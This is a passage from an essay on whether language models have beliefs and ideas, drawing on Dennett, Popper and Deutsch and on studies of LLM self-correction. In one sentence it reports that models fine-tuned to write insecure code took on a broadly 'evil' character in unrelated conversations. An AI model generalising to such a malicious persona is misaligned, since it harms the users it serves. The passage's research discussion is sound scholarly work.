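Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument, based on work by the philosopher Grace Helton, that a state is a belief only if its holder can change it in response to strong evidence. A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so it might seem unable to meet this condition. They reply that a model does adjust to examples and corrections within a conversation. It could therefore have beliefs that last as long as the conversation, even if the information in its parameters never changes.

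In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, a September essay for a general audience, Masley (2026) argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. Masley does not claim that models have experiences or minds like ours. People say that a forklift lifts things, although once only humans and animals did. Masley thinks that using or avoiding words like "think" is misleading when it gives people the wrong idea of what a system can do. Masley also suspects that serious people in 1960 would have called a current model a thinking machine. They might have, but people's reactions to ELIZA show that first impressions are a poor guide. The point about abilities is stronger, because people who deny that AI can think often also predict that it will never discover anything new, and such predictions can turn out to be wrong.

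In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", more neutral terms that leave open whether they have real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA would then have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. Dennett would reply that once the pattern of behaviour is rich enough, there is nothing left to decide.

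### Whose beliefs are they?

The hardest problem for interpretationists is that they need a reasonably stable subject, and a model's answer can change when someone rephrases the question. The same model can also write as a physicist or as a schoolboy who is sure that 5 × 16 is 96. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

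Part of the reply is that people are inconsistent too. Cappelen and Dever observe that eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Belief therefore does not require perfect consistency, but models may still be too inconsistent to have beliefs. They are consistent enough if attributing beliefs to them helps predict their behaviour. If nobody can predict which wordings of a question will produce the answer 80 and which will produce 96, it is of little use to say that the model believes the answer is 80.

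Another reply is that belief comes in degrees, in the sense that a system can fit the pattern of a believer more or less closely. This is different from being more or less confident, as when someone is 70% sure of a date. On this view, a model that answers 80 to nearly every wording of a question, but abandons that answer under pressure, would come close to believing it. Dennett's account allows for this, because predictions can succeed to a greater or lesser extent. The drawback is that there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a model believes something.

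Neither reply deals with the characters that chatbots play. Mallory (2023) holds in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that talking about chatbots as speakers is a kind of make-believe. Fiction shows that prediction alone can mislead, since readers can often guess what Sherlock Holmes will do from the beliefs the stories give him, even though he does not exist and believes nothing. An interpretationist can answer that Holmes does only what Conan Doyle wrote, whereas a chatbot's character answers new questions and places real orders. But Holmes had an author with beliefs of his own, and it is unclear whether a model's characters have anything similar behind them.

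Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to account for a model's apparently changing aims. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another, the next day, has no interest in the game. Or all the characters a model plays might serve a single aim, such as pleasing the user, and some of what they say would then be lies. Almost any output might please someone, so the second suggestion explains something only if it predicts when the model will say things it doesn't believe.

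Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates for the thing that has the beliefs. The model as a whole is a poor candidate because it behaves so differently in different contexts. The hardware is no better, since one step of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. The model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens, is more promising. Chalmers prefers the thread of the conversation itself, which can continue even when the company's software switches to another model partway through.

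The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these, arguing that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting partner we seem to talk to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward the results of its earlier internal processing. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels from the 100 tokens before it. An interpretationist would still ask whether this extensive continuity makes the behaviour coherent.

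Beckmann and Butlin add the character itself as a candidate, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. Developers now train models to adopt an assistant character by default, so their ordinary behaviour is steadier than the range of possible roles suggests. Researchers have also found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code took on a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Knowing the character therefore helps to predict behaviour in new settings, as an interpretationist would hope.

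How much the choice of character matters depends on the belief. The assistant, the physicist and the pirate will probably all say that 5 × 16 is 80, so an interpreter can attribute that belief without deciding which of them holds it. Even the schoolboy's wrong answer may be only a performance, if the model goes back to 80 when the user ends the game and asks it to order the pencils. The interpreter does have to say who holds an opinion about a novel or a wish to be helpful, because these can differ from one character to the next.

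## The view that having ideas means being able to criticise them

On a third view, thinking consists of making guesses and finding out what is wrong with them, so a thinker must be able to criticise ideas as well as hold them. Saying something correct does not show this ability, since a pupil who says that five boxes of 16 pencils hold 80 may only be repeating a teacher. The view comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, and the physicist David Deutsch has applied it to AI.

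### Popper's scheme

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that scientists start with a problem, and he rejected the common view that they collect observations and then derive theories from them. No logical method leads from a problem to a theory, so the scientist has to use imagination. The scientist then uses logic to work out what follows from the theory, and tests it. No number of successes can prove a general law, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. In practice, scientists may doubt the counterexample, and they usually keep a damaged theory until they have a better one.

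Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, wrote the process as a scheme:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem and TT is a tentative theory, which may be partly or wholly wrong. EE is error elimination, through critical discussion or experiment, and P₂ is the new problems that result, which usually nobody plans. For example, people invented the counting numbers but did not decide which would be prime, or that primes would raise very hard questions.

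In the pencil problem, P₁ is the question of how many pencils the school has, and the first guess is 116. The rule about multiples of five eliminates the line "5 × 16 = 96", and therefore the total that depends on it. The new problem is where the extra 16 pencils came from.

Popper thought that evolution follows the same scheme, except that an animal with a fatally wrong expectation dies with it. People can put a theory into words and reject it instead. Criticism therefore depends on language, because a claim has to be stated before anyone can examine it. Popper concluded that our powers of reasoning are "nothing but powers of critical argument". A model's written reasoning may help in a similar way, since the model can find fault with a line once it is in the text. But writing a claim down isn't enough, since the model that counted in sixteens and confirmed 96 had done that too.

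Belief matters much less to Popper than to Dennett and Davidson. Scientists often work on a conjecture without believing it, because they guess that it will be fruitful. On this view, a model without settled beliefs might still be able to think.

### Knowledge without a knower

Popper also distinguished knowledge as a state of someone's mind from knowledge as the content of theories, problems and arguments, which he called "knowledge without a knower". He imagined a computer printing a table of logarithms to 50 decimal places. The table is too cumbersome for libraries, and many of its figures are never read. Popper held that each figure is still knowledge because somebody could decipher it.

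Saying that a text contains an idea is therefore different from saying that the system that produced it has the idea. The computer that printed the table did not need to understand logarithms. A language model could likewise write a text that contains a new idea without having the idea, so a sceptic can admire the text and still doubt that the model has ideas.

A real case of this arose on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced with AI. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet, although the proof checker Lean had certified some of them. One of those proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even roughly optimal solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, could not read the paper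 without help from AI. By Popper's standard, the paper already contained knowledge, because people could come to understand it.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede set a higher standard, requiring a proof to be intelligible and give people insight. Their disagreement with Popper is partly about the definition of "proof". Whichever definition they prefer, mathematicians can be certain that a theorem is true before anyone understands why.

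Popper's account does not answer Searle, because it requires only that somebody could interpret the text, which can be true whether or not its producer understood it. Popper did think that we learn more about how people produce the products of thought by studying those products than by studying the people. This seems too optimistic for language models, because their written reasoning reveals little about the errors that their internal activity registers.

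*The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) argues that Popper never reconciled the independence of knowledge with the creative role of the people who criticise it. His scheme has this gap because a theory can sit unread in a library for centuries but cannot eliminate its own errors. Something has to criticise it, and Deutsch's work on AI is largely about what that something must be like.

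### Deutsch on creating explanations

Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* summarises a 2012 essay by Deutsch about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about anything a person can. Deutsch argued that the laws of physics allow AGI but that building it will take a philosophical breakthrough. He thought researchers did not understand how people create explanations, and that more data would not make up for that.

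One of his examples is that he had seen thousands of dates beginning with 19, yet was not surprised when they began with 20, because he knew how people number years. But a learner that had seen many other sequences of numbers could also work out that 2000 follows 1999. The example counts against crude extrapolation but is weak evidence about models trained on a vast mixture of text.

His argument about testing is stronger. A test of whether a system creates new explanations cannot have an answer key. Suppose someone wants a program that can explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. They cannot test it against a list of acceptable explanations, because to write the list they would have to create the explanations themselves.

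Deutsch therefore denies that anyone can test for AGI the way they test software. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He adds that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and only secondarily about acting on them.

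An explanation must also be a good one. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* quotes, Deutsch says that lasting progress depends on "seeking good explanations through creativity and criticism". Good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that they stop working if someone changes the details. "Somebody was careless" would explain any wrong number of pencils, but "Somebody counted six boxes" explains why the total is exactly 16 too high and would have failed if it had been 13 too high. The second explanation is also easier to criticise, since anyone can count the boxes.

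In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and even that the two are opposites. Deutsch presumably meant that ordinary AI software is better the more closely it follows its makers' specifications, whereas a person can question the task.

### The quantum gravity test

On September 24, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. When he named *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book, the host surprised him by bringing in its author, David Deutsch, by live link from Oxford. According to telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Deutsch said that real intelligence means creating knowledge, not just repeating or remixing it.

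Altman then proposed a test involving gravity, the only one of the four fundamental forces that physicists have not fitted into quantum theory. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes his description of a future model, "GPT-8", that solves this problem. The model could also explain how it did so, what problems it had been thinking about and why it decided to work on this one, though its answer would still look like a language model's output. Altman asked whether that would be enough, and Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes", as reported in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

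So Deutsch, unlike Searle, does not think that being a program rules a system out. He also kept his objection to fixed tests. Nobody has an answer key for quantum gravity, so physicists would have to judge the explanation on its merits. The test would also work only once, because later models could learn the solution from the published work.

The part about the model's story is less secure. A model can write a convincing account of how it reached a result even if the account is false. Physicists would also want other evidence, such as a record of which theories the model tried and why it dropped them.

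Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. This is a fair objection to calling the model generally intelligent, but it matters less to whether the model has ideas, since a physicist who is bad at everything else still has ideas about physics. SlashGear goes further than Deutsch did by treating such a success as a sign of consciousness, which Altman had not asked about.

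Deutsch does not expect today's models to pass. In December 2025 he told Colwell (2025), in *David Deutsch*, that AGI was nowhere near and that large language models were not the way to achieve it. He said they can seem human, but people also see human qualities in their pets. This is consistent with his answer to Altman, since he can say what would convince him and still doubt that it will happen. The interview came before the mathematical results of 2026, so he was not judging them. Those results do not meet the test, which concerns physics, where a theory has to survive observation as well as logic. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, wrote on November 20 that people who celebrate AI's proofs tend to name quantum gravity as the next target.

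### How much help a thinker may have

If thinking requires criticism, it matters whether criticism from outside the model, such as from a proof checker, counts. Scientists routinely rely on others to check their ideas. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that light bends as it passes a massive body, and Arthur Eddington's observations confirmed this in 1919. People still credit Einstein with the idea even though Eddington did the checking. Einstein had worked out a consequence that could have turned out false, so others knew where to look for an error.

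On this view, a language model can rely on an outside check and still have ideas, provided it works out what a failure means. Suppose a model answers that 5 × 16 is 96, and a calculator shows 80. If the model just replaces 96 with 80, it has only copied a correction. It has done some criticism of its own, although the calculator prompted it, if it finds that it added six 16s instead of five and then looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Similarly, a proof checker can show that a step does not follow, but the model still has to decide whether to repair the step, try another approach or give up the conjecture, and whether the theorem is worth proving at all.

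Deutsch's emphasis on choosing motivations raises a similar difficulty. Students and employees usually work on problems that other people give them, but a student who finds a proof for homework surely has the idea behind it. Choosing one's own problems may be part of being a person, or an AGI, but it seems too strict to require it for having an idea.

A weaker and more plausible condition is that a thinker follows up unforeseen problems unprompted. Even someone with an assigned problem has to choose smaller ones along the way, and Popper's scheme suggests looking at what they do with the ones nobody foresaw. If an employee has to share 100 pencils equally among 16 children, four will be left over. A good employee notices this and asks what to do with the extra pencils, rather than reporting that each child gets 6.25. A model that follows up such problems unprompted meets the weaker condition,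 even though a user gave it its original goal.

Critics could add that nobody chooses their motivations from nothing, since these come from evolution and upbringing. Deutsch could answer that people can criticise the aims they grew up with and drop them. Choosing a motivation would then be another case of criticism, and the useful question about a model would be whether it can find good reasons to object to a goal someone has given it.

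### Guessing and filtering

A simple program could solve the pencil problem by trying every number from 1 to 200 and keeping the one that gives 16 when divided by five. It guesses and eliminates errors, so it seems to fit Popper's scheme, yet hardly anyone would say it has an idea. The programmer chose the range and the test, and the program learns nothing from a failure, since it tries 80 after rejecting 79 only because 80 comes next.

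Some people think creativity is the same process with better guesses. A program could generate hypotheses about dark matter, work out their consequences and compare them with the data, without a list of right answers in advance. This is a good but partial reply to Deutsch's claim about testing. Infinitely many hypotheses fit any set of data, including ones with arbitrary details added, so the program would also need to tell good explanations from bad ones. There are also far too many hypotheses to try at random, so finding a good one in a reasonable time would require some way of recognising promising guesses. That ability may be much of what people mean by understanding a problem.

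Criticism seems to require that the reason for a failure shape the next guess. Suppose a model writes fifty proofs independently and a checker accepts the thirty-first. The model has criticised nothing, although its first guesses may be very good. If instead it sees that the first ten attempts all fail because they assume the same false lemma, and then looks for a proof without it, it has learned something about the problem from the failures. The accepted proof could be identical in both cases, so we have to look at the failed attempts to tell whether the model criticised its guesses.

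Training that rewards right answers is harder to classify. It improves the model's later guesses, but the developers chose the standard, and the model does not have to represent what was wrong with any particular answer. This is closer to Popper's account of evolution than to his account of scientists, who can say what is wrong with a theory. But evolution produced people who can criticise ideas, and this kind of training might produce models that can do so too.

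### What the view predicts

Searle's argument implies nothing about how well a model will perform. Bender and Koller expected models to fail where words have to be connected to the world, and interpretationists look for a broad and stable pattern of sensible behaviour. Popper and Deutsch give a reason to look instead at what a system does when a plausible explanation fails.

Suppose two models answer familiar questions equally well. An experimenter gives both a rule that seems reliable, lets them use it in several problems and then presents a result that the rule cannot explain. One model just adds an exception for that result. The other works out which part of the rule is wrong, replaces it and revises the earlier answers that depended on it. An interpretationist could credit both with beliefs about the rule. On the criticism view, the second gives much better evidence of having ideas, and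 it should do better in a long investigation, where an uncorrected mistake can make all the later work wrong.

The view also predicts that if all the criticism has come from an outside check, such as a proof checker, a model's later attempts should be no better than its first once that check is removed. If the model has been doing some of the criticism, its later attempts should still improve, though perhaps more slowly. Experiments on unaided self-correction come close to testing this.

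Finally, a system with ideas should find new problems as well as solve old ones. Evidence of this would be that it pursued a few of its own questions, dropped those that led nowhere and could say what was wrong with them. Counting its questions would not be enough, because a language model can produce a hundred plausible research questions in a minute.

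## Whether models find their mistakes when asked to review an answer

The simplest test of unaided self-correction is to let a model finish an answer, ask it to check its work, and see whether the second answer is better. This differs from the reconsideration that reasoning models do before they answer. On Popper and Deutsch's view, a model that can criticise its own ideas should do better after a review, or at least no worse.

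### Early tests

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and then use the review to answer again. On 200 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also did worse on these problems after a review. GPT-3.5's score fell much further on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to look for problems may have pushed it towards another option.

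Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only when its answer was wrong. With this help, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 75.9% to 84.3%. The score cannot fall under this rule, because the model never revises a right answer. Even random guessing would score higher on a multiple-choice test if only wrong guesses were retried.

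Other gains had different causes. In one writing task, the review request explained the requirements more fully than the original request. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original request, the first attempts scored 81.8% and review lowered the score to 75.1%. Reviews also use extra computation, which can raise a score by itself. Several copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers scored 83.0% on school problems after nine responses, but the most common of nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time.

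GPT-3.5 corrected some of its wrong answers, but it more often changed right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Some of the changes may also have been due to chance, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated tokens partly at random and so might have changed some answers on any second attempt.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

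In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separately tested two of the three steps in self-correction, locating the error and repairing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in most of the solutions, and a program marked it in the rest. Five models then had to find the first wrong step or report that there was no mistake. The best model, GPT-4, succeeded 52.87% of the time, whereas the annotators, who had no special expertise, agreed with each other almost perfectly. Models that examined each step separately were more likely to report mistakes in solutions that had none.

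The researchers then supplied the location of the mistake themselves. Their software removed the wrong step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the software chose a location at random. PaLM 2 could therefore solve many of the problems it had got wrong, once the mistake had been found for it. But this kind of repair requires little criticism, because the model could try again from a point where everything so far was correct without having to say what was wrong with the old step.

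Models that detect more of their mistakes do not necessarily correct more of them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on 500 of the harder school problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it corrected 29% of them when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and corrected 27%. Claude probably corrected some answers by solving the problems again from the beginning, without detecting an error. A corrected answer is therefore weak evidence that the model identified what was wrong with the first one.

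DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models, corrected only 5 of its 30 errors. Li suggests that strong models make fewer arithmetic slips and that their remaining errors come from misunderstanding the problem. This is plausible, but 30 errors is a small sample, and the models classified the errors. GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected fewer errors when Li gave them their own guesses about where the error was, as one would expect if the guesses were poor. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 8 instead of 5.

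Models find their own errors more easily when the solution is divided into clearly separate steps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight models write one observation, calculation or deduction at a time. An outside check flagged wrong answers, and the model then had to find the first faulty step and restart from just before it. Between 36% and 90% of the models' choices kept only correct steps, compared with 17% to 67% when the same solution was one continuous text. A new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed if the part the model kept contained no errors. The researchers treated the verdict of three Claude models as the true location of the first error, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.

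Even when a model is told that its answer has failed, it may not use that information well. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions. Each question had to have an obvious wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not be copied from a published question. In one well-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers told the models which of their questions had failed. The models then explained the failures, wrote themselves some advice and tried again.

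The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. It could not have fallen, because the models replaced only the invalid questions. About 85% of the unsuccessful revisions repeated the same kind of fault, and reasoning models did no better than the others. Popper held that the reason for a failure should shape the next guess, but the models often stated a reason and then made the same kind of mistake again. Other models judged the questions and agreed only moderately with human checkers, so the true rates may differ somewhat.

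### Recovery and harm

A review without outside help can repair wrong answers and also spoil right ones, so a single score hides much of what happened. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counts the two kinds of change separately. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that a review makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Together with the initial accuracy they determine the result:

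change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

If a review corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 3% of its right ones, a model that starts at 60% gains 16 points (0.40 × 0.40) and loses 1.8 (0.60 × 0.03), so its score rises by 14.2 points. At the same rates, a model that starts at 95% gains 2 points (0.05 × 0.40) and loses 2.85 (0.95 × 0.03), so its score falls by 0.85 points.

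The gains and losses balance when the initial accuracy equals the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is 93% with these figures. If a model starts above that, reviewing all its answers would lower its accuracy, so it should review none unless it can identify the ones that need it.

This accounts for part of GPT-4's decline. It began with 191 right answers and only nine wrong ones. Its score fell by eight answers after the first review, so it must have spoilt at least eight, or about 4% of those it had right. That rate is modest, but a model that starts at 95.5% has few wrong answers to correct in return. Tyen and colleagues had noticed the same effect. With the rates they measured on one task, a model that began at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one that began at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

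Zhang applied this accounting to 29 models with openly available parameters. The tests were GSM8K, a set of yes-or-no reading questions called BoolQ, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from statements about correlation. Reviews lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on the causal questions. A few cases show how differently the same formula can work out:

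| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school mathematics | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 |

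The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, yet its score rose by 25.5 points while the larger one's fell. Ranking the models by improvement would therefore make the less reliable reviewer look much better.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave eleven models five different instructions for reviewing the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. Instructions that pushed the models to change their answers led to more additional errors than corrections. Some of what looks like a model's judgement of its own work is therefore a response to how strongly the request implies an error.

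The tests behind these figures used different settings for different models, and some gave a model little room to reason. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its length limit in 650 of 1,319 first attempts, so many of its "first answers" came from unfinished reasoning. Some tests also kept the original answer unless the model clearly asked for a change. Largely because of this rule, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after its review. Zhang could check the individual records for only two of the school mathematics results, those of OLMo and Phi, and tested none of the leading commercial models.

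The most dramatic gain needs particular caution because Llama-3.1-8B's initial score on school problems, 17.4%, is very low. Llama-2, an older but larger model, scored 62.0% on such problems in 2023. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's first answers may have been incomplete or in a format the scoring program could not read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that this problem is common. In models of up to 12 billion parameters, the apparent effects of self-correction came mostly from changes in whether a program could extract an answer from the text. If a model writes "80" in the wrong format and then rewrites it in the right one, its score rises even though it has not corrected any reasoning.

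### Answers that are easy to check

A model can check its answers to some problems without solving them again. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard puzzle called SAT, in which the task is to assign true or false to each variable in a long logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Values that work may be hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed set by putting it into the formula.

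Unaided review worked well in this study. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Claude corrected nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers and changed none of its right ones to wrong. For each of the five models, at most 2.1% of all answers changed from right to wrong. A model that ignored its first answer and tried again would probably have lost more right answers, so the models do seem to have been checking their work.

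The same Claude model did much worse on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. It corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Stav and colleagues found that review generally helped more on the kinds of BBEH problem where answers were easier to verify. The claim that models cannot correct their reasoning was a fair summary of the tests in 2023, but it is now too general. A model may review its answers reliably when it can apply a definite test, such as the rule that a multiple of five ends in 0 or 5, but not when it can only judge the answer a second time.

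In many other tasks, detecting mistakes without outside help remains the weak point. When the models that Samanta and colleagues studied had to decide for themselves which answers were wrong, they corrected 10.8% of their wrong answers and changed 3.9% of their right ones to wrong. At those rates, a review raises accuracy only for a model that starts with less than about 73% of its answers right. Repeated checking made the models more likely to catch an error, but also more likely to reject a correct answer.

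### The same mistake under another label

A model may fail to correct an error because it cannot detect it, or it may detect the error but not mention it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by keeping the error the same and changing only its apparent source. Chatbot software gives a model the whole conversation as one text, with markers that show which parts come from the user, the model itself, a tool such as a calculator, or the system that runs the chatbot. The researchers planted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in the model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In the other versions of the test, they also added an exact copy of the claim under a different marker.

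With arithmetic problems and Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, the results were as follows:

| Where the extra copy appeared | Open rejections of the claim, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No extra copy | 5 |
| In plain brackets | 10 |
| After the word "NOTE" | 11 |
| Between tags that named no source | 12 |
| In a message from the user | 13 |
| In a reply from a calculator | 13 |
| In a memory supplied by the system | 21 |

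Chen and colleagues tested twelve pairings of model and problem type, with 30 problems each. In ten, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model openly rejected the claim, and the most effective label raised that rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. On logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B went from rejecting none of the 30 claims to rejecting 28. In the other two pairings, the model already rejected most of the false claims without an extra copy, which left less room for improvement.

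To test whether the copy works simply by telling the model where to look, the researchers repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning. This raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. General warnings didn't help much either. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, it rejected the claim in only one of 30 cases. But plain brackets doubled the number of rejections, so some of the effect comes from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, and the label adds to it.

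These figures count how often a model openly said that the claim was wrong, not how often it got the problem right. The models frequently worked out the correct answer without mentioning the error, and relabelling made no significant difference to their final answers. This resembles the silent repairs that Yee and colleagues saw in older models. A model that reaches 100 pencils without rejecting "5 × 16 = 96" may still have been able to check the multiplication. If it starts to announce such errors, it may be no better at arithmetic than before.

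Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but did not treat a line of their own reasoning as something separate that they could name and reject. Popper's point was that people can criticise a claim once they have put it into words. For these models, it also mattered whether the words appeared to be their own or someone else's. People also tend to be more lenient towards their own arguments, so this difference is not by itself evidence that the models don't think.

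The researchers planted the errors and kept only problems on which the model had failed to correct itself before they asked for an audit, so the results do not show how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. The results also may not apply to reasoning models. In a small additional test, DeepSeek-R1 openly rejected the false claim every time, whatever the label.

### The self-correction blind spot

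Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did a similar experiment but scored the final answers. The error was sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in an answer that the model had supposedly begun itself. In the simplest case, the text asked for 1 + 1 and then gave 3. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the same error by the user)

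A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when errors are in its own text rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of a user's errors, but after only 28% of the same errors in its own text, has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 openly available models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

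This result may differ from the finding that labels hardly affected final answers because the models were given different instructions. Chen and colleagues asked them to audit their reasoning in every version of that test, whereas Tsui just let them continue. The request to check may have been enough to make the models recalculate, even when they did not report the error. In another test, which used arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved, Chen and colleagues found that the label had a large effect on answers too. The model adopted a false claim planted in its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but adopted the same claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time.

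When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. The word contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to training. In most of the ordinary collections of example conversations Tsui examined, at least half the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections made with reasoning models, the typical example contained between 30 and 170 such words. Further training on only 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

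This is good evidence that models have an unused ability to correct errors, but mainly errors that somebody else has planted. A model that can add would rarely write that 1 + 1 is 3, so it is not surprising that it can correct that error. A model's own mistakes tend to occur where its knowledge or reasoning is weak. Tsui also tested some mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When these were presented as the user's mistakes, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the great majority, then, attribution to the model was not the only obstacle, and the models may have been unable to identify the errors.

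### Tests of late-2026 models

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen newer GPT, Grok and Gemini models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on problems in computer engineering. For each problem, the model had to choose the best of four designs for a system that runs language models, using a simulator that the researchers had deliberately given a flaw. The design the simulator recommended was still the best one in half the problems, but the flaw made the recommendation wrong in the other half. A model that always trusted the simulator, or always rejected it, could therefore get at most half the problems right.

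After choosing, each model had to review its choice, without being told whether it was right, and name any flaw it thought important. GPT-5.6 Sol made 31 corrections and 10 new errors in 174 choices, so its score rose by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 corrections and 15 new errors, so its score rose by 1 point. The formula for recovery and harm is therefore still useful for recent models, because they can change many answers with very little overall benefit.

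The problems came in pairs with the same flaw and the same recommendation, which was right in one problem and wrong in the other. The two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved both problems of a pair in 79 and 65 of 87 attempts, respectively, while every other model did so in fewer than half. These two were already quick to find fault, and the review helped them mainly by leading them to accept good recommendations they had at first rejected.

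Across all the models, about a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. Even GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which identified the flaw nearly every time, sometimes abandoned a recommendation that the flaw did not affect. On the criticism view, deciding how to respond to a flaw is a harder test than spotting a wrong product, because the model has to work out what the error changes, as a scientist does when deciding whether a faulty instrument has ruined an experiment.

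These gains do not measure unaided self-correction alone, because the request for a review prompted the models to look for possible flaws and let them open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered part of the simulator in 80% of its conversations, but in only 4% before making its first choice. Some of its 31 corrections may therefore have come from reading the evidence for the first time. Hwang and colleagues did not compare the review with a second independent attempt or with another use of the same amount of extra computing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reconsidering the first answer.

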